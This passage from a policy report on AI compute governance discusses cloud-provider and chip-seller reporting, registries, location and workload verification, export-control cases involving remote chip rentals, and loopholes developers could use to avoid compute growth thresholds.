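The rental of Colossus 1 became public in such detail because SpaceX needed to sell shares to the public. When a private developer rents from a private cloud company, neither has to publish the contract. Even a listed provider can identify its largest customers by letters instead of names, as CoreWeave does. Developers may also name their partners without saying how much each supplies. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) lists OpenAI's partners in August 2026, including Microsoft, Oracle, Cerebras and SoftBank, but gives no capacity for any of them.

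Several tenants can also share one building. Colossus 2 holds chips for SpaceX's own laboratory and some for Anthropic, and they look the same from the outside, so knowing the site's total power isn't enough to calculate either company's growth. Google's fleet presents the same problem on a larger scale. Its finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute served cloud customers in 2025, but some of that half runs Google DeepMind's models for businesses and some goes to outside developers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of the whole fleet at between 32% and 67%, which alone introduces about a factor of two of uncertainty.

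Announced capacity also differs from working capacity. In January 2025 OpenAI committed to securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029, and in April 2026 it announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed that goal. A few months earlier, it had been using about 1.9 GW. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes an investor memo that refers to over 8 GW OpenAI had "identified" and a plan for 30 GW by 2030. Treating "secured" or "identified" gigawatts as working capacity would have overstated OpenAI's compute several times over.

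Outsiders can sometimes use a provider's accounts to check how much of a contract's computing capacity has been delivered. Meta signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave in 2025 that would average about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, only two customers, probably Microsoft and OpenAI, each made up more than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue. Meta's share must therefore have been at most 10%, or about $800 million a year, which is roughly a third of the contract's average. This check worked only because CoreWeave is small enough for one contract to be a large share of its revenue, which the same contract would not be at Microsoft or Google.

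Some contracts leave open how much compute the customer will get. In March 2026, Meta was obliged to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but that obligation may shrink if the provider finds other customers for the capacity. Meta does not disclose the provider or the number of chips in its accounts, so a regulator would have to ask one of the two companies.

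## What cloud providers and chip sellers could report

A regulator with legal powers could see much more than an outsider, because the companies that sell, own and rent out AI chips already record who receives them. Only the developer's records show its total compute, and a developer trying to stay below a threshold has a reason to understate it. The procedure below combines several proposals for checking that total against other companies' records. None of the laws described so far requires the whole procedure.

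### Building one customer's total

The regulator would need reports from three kinds of company. Chip sellers would report the buyer, chip type, number of chips, date and destination for each delivery. Owners would report where their chips are and who leases them. Cloud providers would report how much capacity each large customer has reserved and how much it has used.

The table applies this to the developer in the worked example, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents in January. Suppose two cloud providers supply its July cloud capacity, and the second provider's customer is a differently named research company that the developer owns.

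| Who reports | What the company reports for 1 July | Running total for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | 70,000 delivered to the developer | 70,000 |
| Special-purpose vehicle | 70,000 leased to the developer | 140,000 |
| First cloud provider | 60,000 in service for the developer | 200,000 |
| Second cloud provider | 50,000 in service for the research company | 250,000 |

The total is 2.5 times the January figure, so the developer crosses the threshold of 2. If the regulator did not know who owned the research company, it would count 200,000, which is exactly 2 times the January figure. The rule would then not apply, because it covers only growth above 2 times. If the regulator left out the lease instead, it would count 180,000, or 1.8 times.

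The regulator therefore needs an identifier that links affiliates. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests that providers collect a tax number or its equivalent from each large customer, along with the names of its beneficial owners. Beneficial owners are the people who exercise substantial control over a company or hold at least 25% of it. Ownership alone will not connect every company that matters. A 25% test applied to companies would not link Meta to the joint venture that owns Hyperion, because Meta holds only 20%, but the lease would link them.

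Cloud providers should report both reserved and used capacity, because a customer may reserve chips and leave them idle, or rent chips on demand without reserving any. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so the regulator can divide the chip-hours billed by the hours in the period to get the average number of chips in use. In a 30-day month, 36 million chip-hours equal 50,000 chips running constantly. But a customer that rented 60,000 chips for ten days would average only 20,000 over the month, so the report should also include the highest number in use at one time.

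Many chips would appear twice in these reports, first in a seller's deliveries to a cloud company and then in the cloud company's report on its customer. The regulator would count them only toward the customer's total, but sellers' reports would usually give the earliest warning of rapid growth. To calculate growth, the regulator would need figures from six months earlier, so the first calculation would come half a year after the first filing unless companies supplied past figures.

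### The know-your-customer proposal

The idea of getting this information from cloud providers comes from banking. US law requires banks to verify their customers' identities, find out who ultimately owns them and report suspicious activity, mainly to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. Egan and Heim proposed similar duties for companies that supply AI compute, an idea Microsoft had already raised.

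Egan and Heim's scheme would apply to customers above a threshold of total operations, initially set at about the amount used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. A provider can convert chip-hours into operations without looking at a customer's code or data. It would warn customers as they approached the threshold, for example at 50% and 80%, and cut off any who reached it without completing the identity checks. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or clearly as much as one.

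This is a threshold on the amount of usage, and each provider applies it to its own customers. But two of the possible duties Egan and Heim list concern growth. Providers would watch for customers whose cloud purchases grow beyond what their stated project should need, and would report requests for far more compute than the leading models typically take. Neither duty involves comparing a customer's total with its own past total, so a growth threshold would be new to the scheme.

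Egan and Heim write that US regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money across several days or accounts. Congress has since made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Compute buyers could similarly split a large order among several providers or customer names.

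### What a provider can and cannot see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes compute providers as intermediaries between developers and regulators, with four roles: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and denying compute to customers who break the rules. A growth threshold would mainly require record-keeping, plus checks on customers' identities. The regulator could calculate growth without providers inspecting customers' work or cutting anyone off.

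Most of the necessary records already exist. Heim and colleagues found from privacy policies and conversations with providers that providers collect names, billing addresses, payment details and the IP addresses customers connect from. For billing, they record which chips a customer rents and for how many hours. They also track power consumption and network traffic to keep their systems running. Customers can fake much of the identity information but can hardly alter the billing records, so a provider is likely to know how much compute it supplies more reliably than it knows who receives it.

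Cloud services are usually designed so that the provider cannot read a customer's code or data. Some providers offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps data unreadable even to the company running the machines. This prevents the provider from checking what a customer is training, but the provider still has to know how many chips it has rented out.

No provider can see what its customers rent from rivals, so a developer that divides its rentals among several providers can look small to each. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to detect such cases, but competition law may restrict this. They note that US authorities have said a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyberattacks would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they recommend similar guidance for compute. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method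 that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

Reporting to a regulator would be simpler, because providers would not have to exchange anything with one another. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form so that their totals can be combined and developers cannot escape a rule by splitting work among providers. Each provider's reporting level would have to be much lower than the floor for the total. If providers reported every customer with more than 5,000 H100-equivalents, a developer would need at least eleven providers to exceed a floor of 50,000 without appearing in any report. Few developers would want to run frontier work on so many small clusters, because training is faster on one large cluster with fast internal connections.

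### Checking declarations against sales

Owners might fail to declare some of their chips. The regulator can look for missing ones by comparing the owners' declarations with the sellers' records, using a simple balance:

chips sold − chips retired = chips declared by all owners

Suppose sellers have delivered 1,000,000 chips since the records began and owners have reported retiring 60,000. Owners should declare the remaining 940,000, but their declarations add up to 890,000, so 50,000 chips are missing. The regulator then compares deliveries and declarations for each buyer and finds that one company received 120,000 chips, retired none and declares only 70,000. It can then question that company and inspect its buildings.

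The gap does not show whether the buyer resold the chips without telling anyone, stored them in a warehouse, lost them to smugglers or hid them in an undeclared data centre. Ordinary delays can also produce gaps. If sellers deliver 40,000 chips a week and owners declare them two weeks after arrival, 80,000 chips will be missing from the declarations at any time, more than in the example. Every company therefore has to report for the same date and include chips that it has received but not yet installed.

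An owner could also close the gap by reporting working chips as retired. To prevent this, the regulator could require the serial number of each retired chip and proof that it was destroyed or resold. It should also count chips by type before converting the totals into H100-equivalents, so that rounding is not mistaken for missing hardware.

Public estimates are much too rough for this check. In Epoch AI's worldwide figures, the gap between chips sold and chips in operation is several million H100-equivalents, so an undeclared fleet of 50,000 would not be detectable from them.

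#### Why the check misses a hidden tenant

The balance can reveal missing hardware, but not a developer that rents declared hardware under another name. In the worked example, the seller delivered 50,000 chips to the second cloud provider, which declares all of them, so nothing is missing. If the developer controls the research company through a secret agreement instead of owning it openly, the regulator counts 200,000 chips for the developer and has no reason to look further.

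A second balance, for each provider, would help a little. The capacity it rents out, uses itself and leaves idle should add up to everything it owns. A provider that listed a secret customer's chips as idle would have trouble explaining their high electricity use. But this balance also comes out right if the research company has a contract and pays its bills. Finding the true tenant would require evidence about control, such as who funds the research company, who employs the people with access to the machines and who receives the finished models.

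#### A registry of chips

In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that BIS track sales of US chips, which would provide much of the sales information for such a check. Chipmakers would identify their customers, mainly to keep chips away from untrusted buyers, and BIS would use the chipmakers' information to maintain a registry. The one-paragraph recommendation sets out no duties for owners or cloud providers, so it covers only the first of the steps above.

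The proposal also assumes that tighter controls on chipmaking equipment will leave nearly all AI chip production to US companies. A registry of US sales would miss chips that Chinese companies made and sold. It could also miss some of the most important US chips, which are not sold in the ordinary way. To include Google's own TPUs, which make up most of its fleet, the registry would have to record deliveries from Google's manufacturing partners as well as sales by companies like Nvidia.

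Some existing reporting rules already collect part of the information such a registry would hold. Heim and colleagues point to an EU requirement that data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their installed power and energy use. That much power can run only about 345 H100s, so the rule covers much smaller sites than a growth threshold would need. However, it applies to buildings and does not cover their tenants. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

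The US remote-access rule of the same month requires a licence for chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States. The exemption comes with a reporting duty, though law firms differ on who must report. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the company that exports or transfers the chips must report, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says recipients must report monthly. Either way, the reports could help BIS track part of US companies' compute growth in the five countries, although the rule does not require it to calculate a total.

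### Which technical supports exist?

The basic reports require only accurate records and penalties for false ones, not new technology. Technical tools could make the reports harder to falsify. The table separates tools already in use from experiments and proposals.

| Tool | State in December 2026 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and owners | Proposal | None; only partial reporting duties exist |
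| Chip location checks | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs, by Nvidia's count | Coverage is known, effectiveness is not |
| Identifying the type of workload | Experiments | About 95% accuracy in one set of tests |
| Verifying details of a workload | Early research and proposals | Few working prototypes |

#### Location checks

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the most widely used of these tools. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server sends data from the chips to a service Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, it also uses cryptography to confirm that the parts are genuine. The system estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that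 responds within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

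The tool still covers only a small part of the world's AI compute. If each of the 100,000 GPUs had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, they would equal a little over 1% of the compute that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. The requirement also leaves out data centres in the United States, where many of the largest AI sites are.

Congress may soon require location checks. The Chip Security Act, which passed a House committee in March 2026, would also require chipmakers to report credible information that someone has diverted their chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include the act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The original bill required location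 verification, but the version Eastland describes would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad. Inventory monitoring would be more useful for the cross-check, which depends on knowing how many chips an owner still has. Nvidia and other companies had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

Location checks could make hardware records more reliable by showing whether chips are at their declared site or their owner has moved them. But TecnoAndroid notes that a chip's location does not show who is using its computing power, so these checks are no better than sales records at finding someone who is renting the chips secretly.

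#### Workload verification

Providers can sometimes use power use and network traffic to tell what kind of work their chips are doing. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment on data from more than 3,000 workloads, in which a program distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. They doubt the program would be as accurate in real data centres, because the experimenters mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate would mean misclassifying about one workload in 20, and customers might disguise what they were doing.

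A report from the Institute for Progress describes more ambitious methods. Meters could record a data centre's power use, from which the type of work could be inferred. Chips could produce cryptographic proof of how they were used. Inspectors could re-run a small sample of computations to check them, or have a trusted AI system examine confidential records, report only whether there was a violation and then wipe its memory. None of these methods is mature. By the report's estimate, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification, and most of the promising methods do not yet have working prototypes.

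To speed this up, the Institute for Progress proposes a consortium of government and industry, shared hardware for testing, and eventually a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It also suggests a competition in which teams make mock agreements about how to use small clusters, then win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for catching another team cheating. The clusters would use less than one megawatt, which limits them to about 700 H100s, so success would not show whether the methods work at frontier scale.

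Workload verification matters less for a growth threshold than for an agreement to limit particular kinds of research, because the threshold counts computing capacity regardless of what the chips are doing. The Institute for Progress thinks the threat of legal action may make enforcement within one country feasible today, without new verification technology. Workload verification would matter after a developer crossed the threshold, when the regulator wanted to know whether the new chips were serving customers or training a more capable model.

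### Secrecy and cost

Developers may object that their compute contracts are trade secrets. A rival could use them to guess when the next model will appear or how badly a company needs chips. Customers may also distrust a cloud provider that has to report on them. Egan and Heim reply that the checks can use information providers already hold for billing, without access to code or data. Heim and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect data about people much more than data about companies. The regulator could also keep the filings confidential and publish only combined figures for the industry.

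These replies address concerns about competitors learning company secrets better than they address concerns about the government's own access. A database of every large cluster, its owner and its tenants would be valuable to foreign spies, and officials could misuse it to favour one company. One safeguard would be to collect only the data needed to calculate growth, such as chip counts, dates, locations and who controls the chips.

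Cost is a more serious objection if the rules cover too many companies. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Compute rules should cost far less, because few companies rent chips on a large scale and they already keep most of the records. The cross-check is the exception, since in principle it needs a declaration from every owner, including universities with a few dozen chips. A regulator could exempt small owners and assume that they still have every chip sellers delivered to them. This would introduce some error, mostly about chips that do not matter for frontier development.

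The government would have costs too. Egan and Heim say the US agency that enforces the banking rules had a 2024 federal budget of $229 million, including funding for 350 staff. The Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million a year to cover all the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. A compute registry would need only part of either sum, but its staff would have to understand both chips and corporate ownership.

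### Providers that are developers or investors

Some providers would have to report on themselves or on companies they have invested in. Google supplies compute to its own laboratory and to Anthropic, while Amazon has invested in Anthropic and built a campus for it. A provider could understate a partner's compute to keep it below the threshold, or overstate a competitor's to prompt an inspection.

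Heim and colleagues argue that a company must not escape the rules by calling its use "internal", so a provider's own laboratory should count as a customer. In the United States, this might require new legal authority. Egan and Heim thought that existing powers over cloud companies would probably not cover compute that a company uses itself.

The cross-check limits how much a provider can hide, because its declared fleet must match the sellers' deliveries, but it cannot show how the provider divides that fleet. If Google more than doubled Google DeepMind's share of its chips within six months, the laboratory would cross the threshold even if Google received no new chips. Only Google's internal allocation records would show this, so an outside auditor would need access to them. The auditor could also compare a provider's reports on its partners with the contracts and bills.

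### Providers abroad

A developer might also rent from a foreign provider that the regulator has no power over. The Institute for Progress notes that both US and Chinese developers already use large amounts of compute in third countries. If only one country imposed the duties, some customers might move their work elsewhere. Egan and Heim warn that this could weaken that country's cloud industry over time.

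The simplest way to learn about a US developer's foreign contracts is to require the developer to declare them. Auditors could check the declarations against its bank records and accounts. The United States also has influence over foreign providers because most of them want American chips. The November 2026 rule already uses this influence. According to the National Law Review, if a foreign data centre refuses to provide enough information about its customer checks, exporters must resolve the problem before shipping. Katten adds that the rule extends to customers that train or provide models for a restricted company, even if that company rents nothing itself. A similar condition could require foreign providers to report how much capacity each large customer controls.

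In the longer term, Egan and Heim want an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to apply them. Such a body could help regulators in different countries combine their reports on the same customer.

Some countries would probably refuse to take part. The Institute for Progress recommends that US intelligence agencies learn to monitor compute in those countries without their help, using intercepted communications, informants, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain. It compares this to how intelligence agencies track nuclear material in support of international inspectors. These methods are better suited to finding a large undeclared data centre than to identifying one tenant inside a declared one. If a developer used a front company to rent non-American chips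 from a provider in such a country, neither a seller's record nor an export condition would reveal it. The regulator would then depend on tracing payments or on an insider coming forward, which is one reason Egan and Heim suggest rewards for whistleblowers.

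## Recorded cases of switching channels

The best-recorded cases of channel switching come from US export controls on AI chips. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China and to companies headquartered there. Until November 2026, the rules arguably left those companies free to use the chips remotely in other countries, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

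These cases show companies switching channels under export controls. They do not show anyone evading a growth threshold, because no government has applied one to compute. Companies would probably make less effort to avoid a growth threshold than an export control, because a threshold might only require them to file a report, while an export control can deny them the chips altogether. Much of the evidence consists of allegations and of press reports with anonymous sources.

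### Renting chips in other countries

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the leading importers of advanced US chips as the United States tightened its controls on sales to China. National Law Review attributes this mainly to new data centres that supplied computing power to China, but adds that some of the chips were probably smuggled. Import totals do not show how many chips went to the data centres and how many to smugglers.

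ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was an early example. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had been adding around 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. By his account, Meta had about that much capacity worldwide at the start of 2024. These are one analyst's spoken estimates, and a country's data-centre capacity does not show how many chips any one tenant uses.

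In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged in a post on X that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia-equipped servers in Thailand. He also alleged that Moonshot had distilled US models, meaning that it had trained K3 on their outputs. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reports the post but gives no number of servers, no supporting evidence and no reply from Moonshot.

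Moonshot was also reportedly in talks with at least one European data centre to lease clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia Blackwell chips before the United States restricted such rentals. It mainly wanted the chips to run finished models but also asked about training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, which cites CNBC.

The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) describes a $150 million contract that Moonshot reportedly signed in Indonesia to rent Nvidia B300 chips from a Southeast Asian cloud company, starting as early as 2027. Moonshot withdrew after the new US rule came out in November. The Information first reported the deal, citing two people with direct knowledge of it. Moonshot has not publicly confirmed it, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo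 de US$ 150 milhões* (2026).

The reports on the Indonesian deal do not give the number of chips it covered. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, $150 million would pay for about 8,600 H100-equivalents for one year, or 2,900 for three years. Moonshot reportedly agreed to pay about half the price, or $75 million, upfront, when around 15% is typical. Such a large payment before the chips are running could give a regulator earlier warning than a monthly bill.

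### Subsidiaries and intermediaries

A company that cannot import chips directly might try to buy them through a foreign subsidiary. US rules require a licence for exports to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or parent company is in China, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. Registering a subsidiary in Singapore therefore does not remove the requirement, but the seller has to know who owns the buyer.

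Independent intermediaries are harder to identify because they may have no Chinese owner. In April 2025 the managing director of SiS Distribution, a Thai technology distributor, expressed concern that local customers might order AI servers on behalf of Chinese buyers. The company was checking its dealers and their customers, according to the Bangkok Post's *Tech sector braces for new US export rules*. This shows that a seller thought the risk was real, but it does not document such a purchase.

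*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed International, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips. The US government reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, also reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned days before the November rule, amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed. None of this proves what Megaspeed supplied or to whom, and many companies thought selling remote access was legal at the time.

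### A prosecution in Taiwan

In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people in connection with the smuggling of Supermicro servers to China. Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. A month earlier, Taiwanese authorities had detained an Nvidia employee on suspicion of falsifying documents, but Tom's Hardware does not say that the cases are connected. Its report does not give the number of servers, name a Chinese user or include comment from either company.

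An indictment is an untested accusation, but it is stronger evidence than a post on X because prosecutors have to support it in court. The alleged smuggling also differs from the rentals in Thailand and Indonesia, because a company that rents a server leaves a contract and regular bills with its provider, while a smuggler has to keep the server's destination out of the seller's records.

### What each rule would have detected

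The table compares a rule on purchases, a rule on cloud contracts and a growth threshold on total compute, as if all three applied to foreign suppliers. This overstates their reach, because US regulators had no general power to collect records from Thai or Indonesian data centres.

| Case | Rule on purchases | Rule on cloud contracts | Growth threshold on total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's alleged use of servers in Thailand | The owner's purchases, but nothing at Moonshot | The rental, if the provider knew its customer | Moonshot's growth, if its total was above the floor |
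| Moonshot's reported contract in Indonesia | Nothing at Moonshot | The contract, from the date of signing | Nothing, unless the rule counted capacity not yet in service |
| Megaspeed's suspected sales of remote access | Megaspeed's purchases | Its customers, if it identified them | Growth at those customers, from the same records |
| Servers allegedly smuggled from Taiwan | The declared buyer | Nothing | Nothing, unless inspectors found the servers or their user declared them |

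In every row, the purchase rule fails to identify who uses the chips. The growth threshold does better with rentals, but it depends on the same records as the cloud rule and would not have found smuggled servers by itself. Comparing sales with owners' declarations might have found them if the declared buyer had to account for every server it received.

A floor chosen with the largest American developers in mind could exempt a developer that officials consider important enough to change export law over. Suppose Moonshot had controlled 10,000 H100-equivalents, an invented figure, and had leased the smallest European cluster under discussion. If each Blackwell chip did as much work as a GB200, the cluster's 8,000 chips would equal about 20,000 H100-equivalents. Moonshot's total would have tripled to 30,000, still below the illustrative floor of 50,000. Adding the Indonesian chips would have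 brought it to at most 39,000. According to The Information's reporting, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one of the driving forces behind the new export rule.

### Lawful switching and concealment

For most of this period the renting companies had good reason to think they were acting legally. BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity was not exporting, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (December 2023), Heim and Egan told BIS that the controls did not prohibit Chinese companies from renting controlled chips. They advised against a general ban on such rentals, partly because a government can cut off rented compute at any time but cannot do the same to an exported chip.

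In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to cloud companies that train AI models for Chinese firms was a "red flag" for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS told suppliers to be careful but did not prohibit ordinary commercial rentals.

BIS now says its earlier rules already required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips, or if it was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of the computing power. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves, according to WilmerHale. If Moonshot did use servers in Thailand, the legality of the rental under this interpretation could depend on its share of the data centre's computing power, which Kratsios did not specify in his allegation.

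Nvidia reportedly told its data-centre customers not to give Chinese companies more than 49% of their capacity. A limit on each site's share does little to limit a tenant's total. A company that rented 49% of a data centre with 20,000 chips would get 9,800, and one that rented 49% of five such sites would get 49,000. A growth threshold would apply to the total across all five.

Counting lawful rentals should be fairly easy once a rule includes them, because both parties keep records and neither has much reason to hide the deal. Finding concealed chips requires inspections, investigators and penalties. The recorded cases cannot show whether lawful rental or smuggling is more common, since successful smugglers leave few records. Making a channel illegal may also lead some of its users to conceal what they do. Some former renters may do without the chips, as Moonshot reportedly did in Indonesia,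 but others may look for a provider that checks its customers less closely.

### The dispute over the remote-access rule

In August 2026 the US government was still considering a rule on remote access and expected to show it to trade groups as early as September. BIS released the rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. The main dispute is whether BIS has the power to regulate computing that one company rents to another.

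BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the agency has traditionally regulated physical goods, software and technology. While the rule was under discussion, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie told The Information it was "widely acknowledged" that the Commerce Department could not enforce a regulation on remote access. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export law to chips used through the cloud. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the bill to act. The House has passed the bill, but it had not become law when the rule came out, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

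BIS tries to avoid the problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental. A supplier that knows a data centre will rent too much capacity to a restricted company needs a licence to ship chips there. BIS's legal position looks weakest when a data centre already has its chips and later takes on such a customer. BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer" within the country, which also requires a licence, even though the chips may stay in the same racks with the same owner. WilmerHale also points out that data centres already serving restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027, but that the rule does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift.

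BIS (2026) defends the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. That aim is reasonable, because a ban on buying chips achieves much less if the same company can rent them abroad, but it does not settle whether Congress gave BIS the power to issue the rule. BIS also says in its press release that it issued a rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (Moroses, 2026) reports that China has also objected, calling the move contrary to the consensus between US and Chinese leaders.

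The rule remained in force in early December 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment, and BIS could still revise it. National Law Review gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

A growth threshold for American developers could not rely on the same powers, because a developer in California who rents chips in Texas isn't exporting anything. Congress would probably have to pass a law that explicitly covers rented compute.

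### Split contracts and partners' capacity

A developer could also evade a growth threshold without hiding any hardware, for example by dividing its contracts among affiliates. An aggregation rule counters this by adding the contracts together. One way to write such a rule is to test who a customer's ultimate parent is, as the November rule does.

Aggregation works only if the regulator knows about every affiliate. In the earlier example of the differently named research company, the regulator missed one affiliate, which was enough to keep the developer's counted total below the threshold.

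As an additional safeguard, Heim and Egan suggest that US cloud companies report every six months how much compute they contract to each region, including contracts too small to require identity checks. A sudden rise in small contracts could mean that someone is splitting a large one. But the reports would not show who was behind the rise, and one developer's growth could be hard to notice in a large market. If a developer added 40,000 H100-equivalents, the total would rise by 40% in a region that had 100,000 but by only 4% in a region that had a million.

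A developer could also have a partner rent the chips, train a model to the developer's specifications and hand it over. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the November rule covers such partners if the supplier "knows" what they are doing, which includes being aware of a high probability that they are doing it. A growth threshold could similarly count a partner's chips as the developer's when the partner is following the developer's instructions.

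That countermeasure is less clear for joint research. If two companies contribute equally to a project and both keep the model, counting the chips only for the company that signed the contract creates a loophole. Counting them for both companies double-counts the chips, but it is safer when the rule leads only to a report.

A partner can also free up chips that a developer already has. Heim and Egan point out that Chinese companies could send many small tasks to the cloud and keep their domestic chips for training. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, of which 60,000 serve customers and 40,000 train models. If a partner serves half of those customers on its own hardware, the developer can move 30,000 chips to training. Its training capacity rises by 75%, while its total number of chips stays the same. The regulator could detect this by asking how the developer divides its chips between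 uses, but the answer could be out of date within days because many chips can do either job.

### Deliveries timed around a rule

In April 2025 the chief executive of Siam AI, a Thai cloud company, told the Bangkok Post that the company had rushed to import all its chip orders before 15 May, when companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. The case is small, and the change in timing was apparently lawful. A manager at another data-centre company thought Chinese firms might speed up their purchases to beat the same deadline.

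A developer could stay below a growth threshold by taking some deliveries just before the first measurement. Suppose the threshold is a factor of 2, and a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents plans to add 250,000. If all of them arrive after the first measurement, its total grows by a factor of 3.5. If 100,000 of them arrive the week before, the starting total is 200,000 and grows by a factor of only 1.75.

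The regulator could prevent this by setting a starting date earlier than the rule's announcement, but it would then have to rely on records that companies kept for other purposes. After the first measurement, monthly comparisons would make timing harder. The regulator could also count contracts when companies sign them, because a developer can delay a delivery more easily than it can forgo the contract. But if Moonshot's Indonesian contract was real, that method would have counted compute that Moonshot never received, which is another reason to ask for both contracted and working capacity.

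Transition periods let businesses adjust to new rules, but they also leave time for a lot of computing. BIS allowed shipments already on their way to proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, and gave existing data centres 90 days to obtain licences. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, three times the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. A regulator could require reports during the transition, even if it did not yet impose any limits.

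### Acquiring a model instead of chips

A developer may not need more compute if it can build on someone else's model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that could let developers stay below training compute thresholds. The table gives the paper's estimates and adds how each technique would affect a growth threshold on total compute.

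| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Growth threshold on total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on selected data | About 2% better performance once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original training compute | Counts the chips used |
| Model reuse | Trains a new model with help from an existing one, for instance by distillation | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Misses the existing model if another company trained it |
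| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | 20–76% less training compute | Misses the original model if another company trained it |
| Extra inference | Lets a model compute more for each answer | 100 to 1,000 times more inference can replace about 100 times more training | Counts the chips used |

Fine-tuning and extra inference are loopholes mainly in rules about training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25. The total exceeds the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^26, but it was unclear whether the order counted fine-tuning. A threshold based on growth in compute avoids this question.

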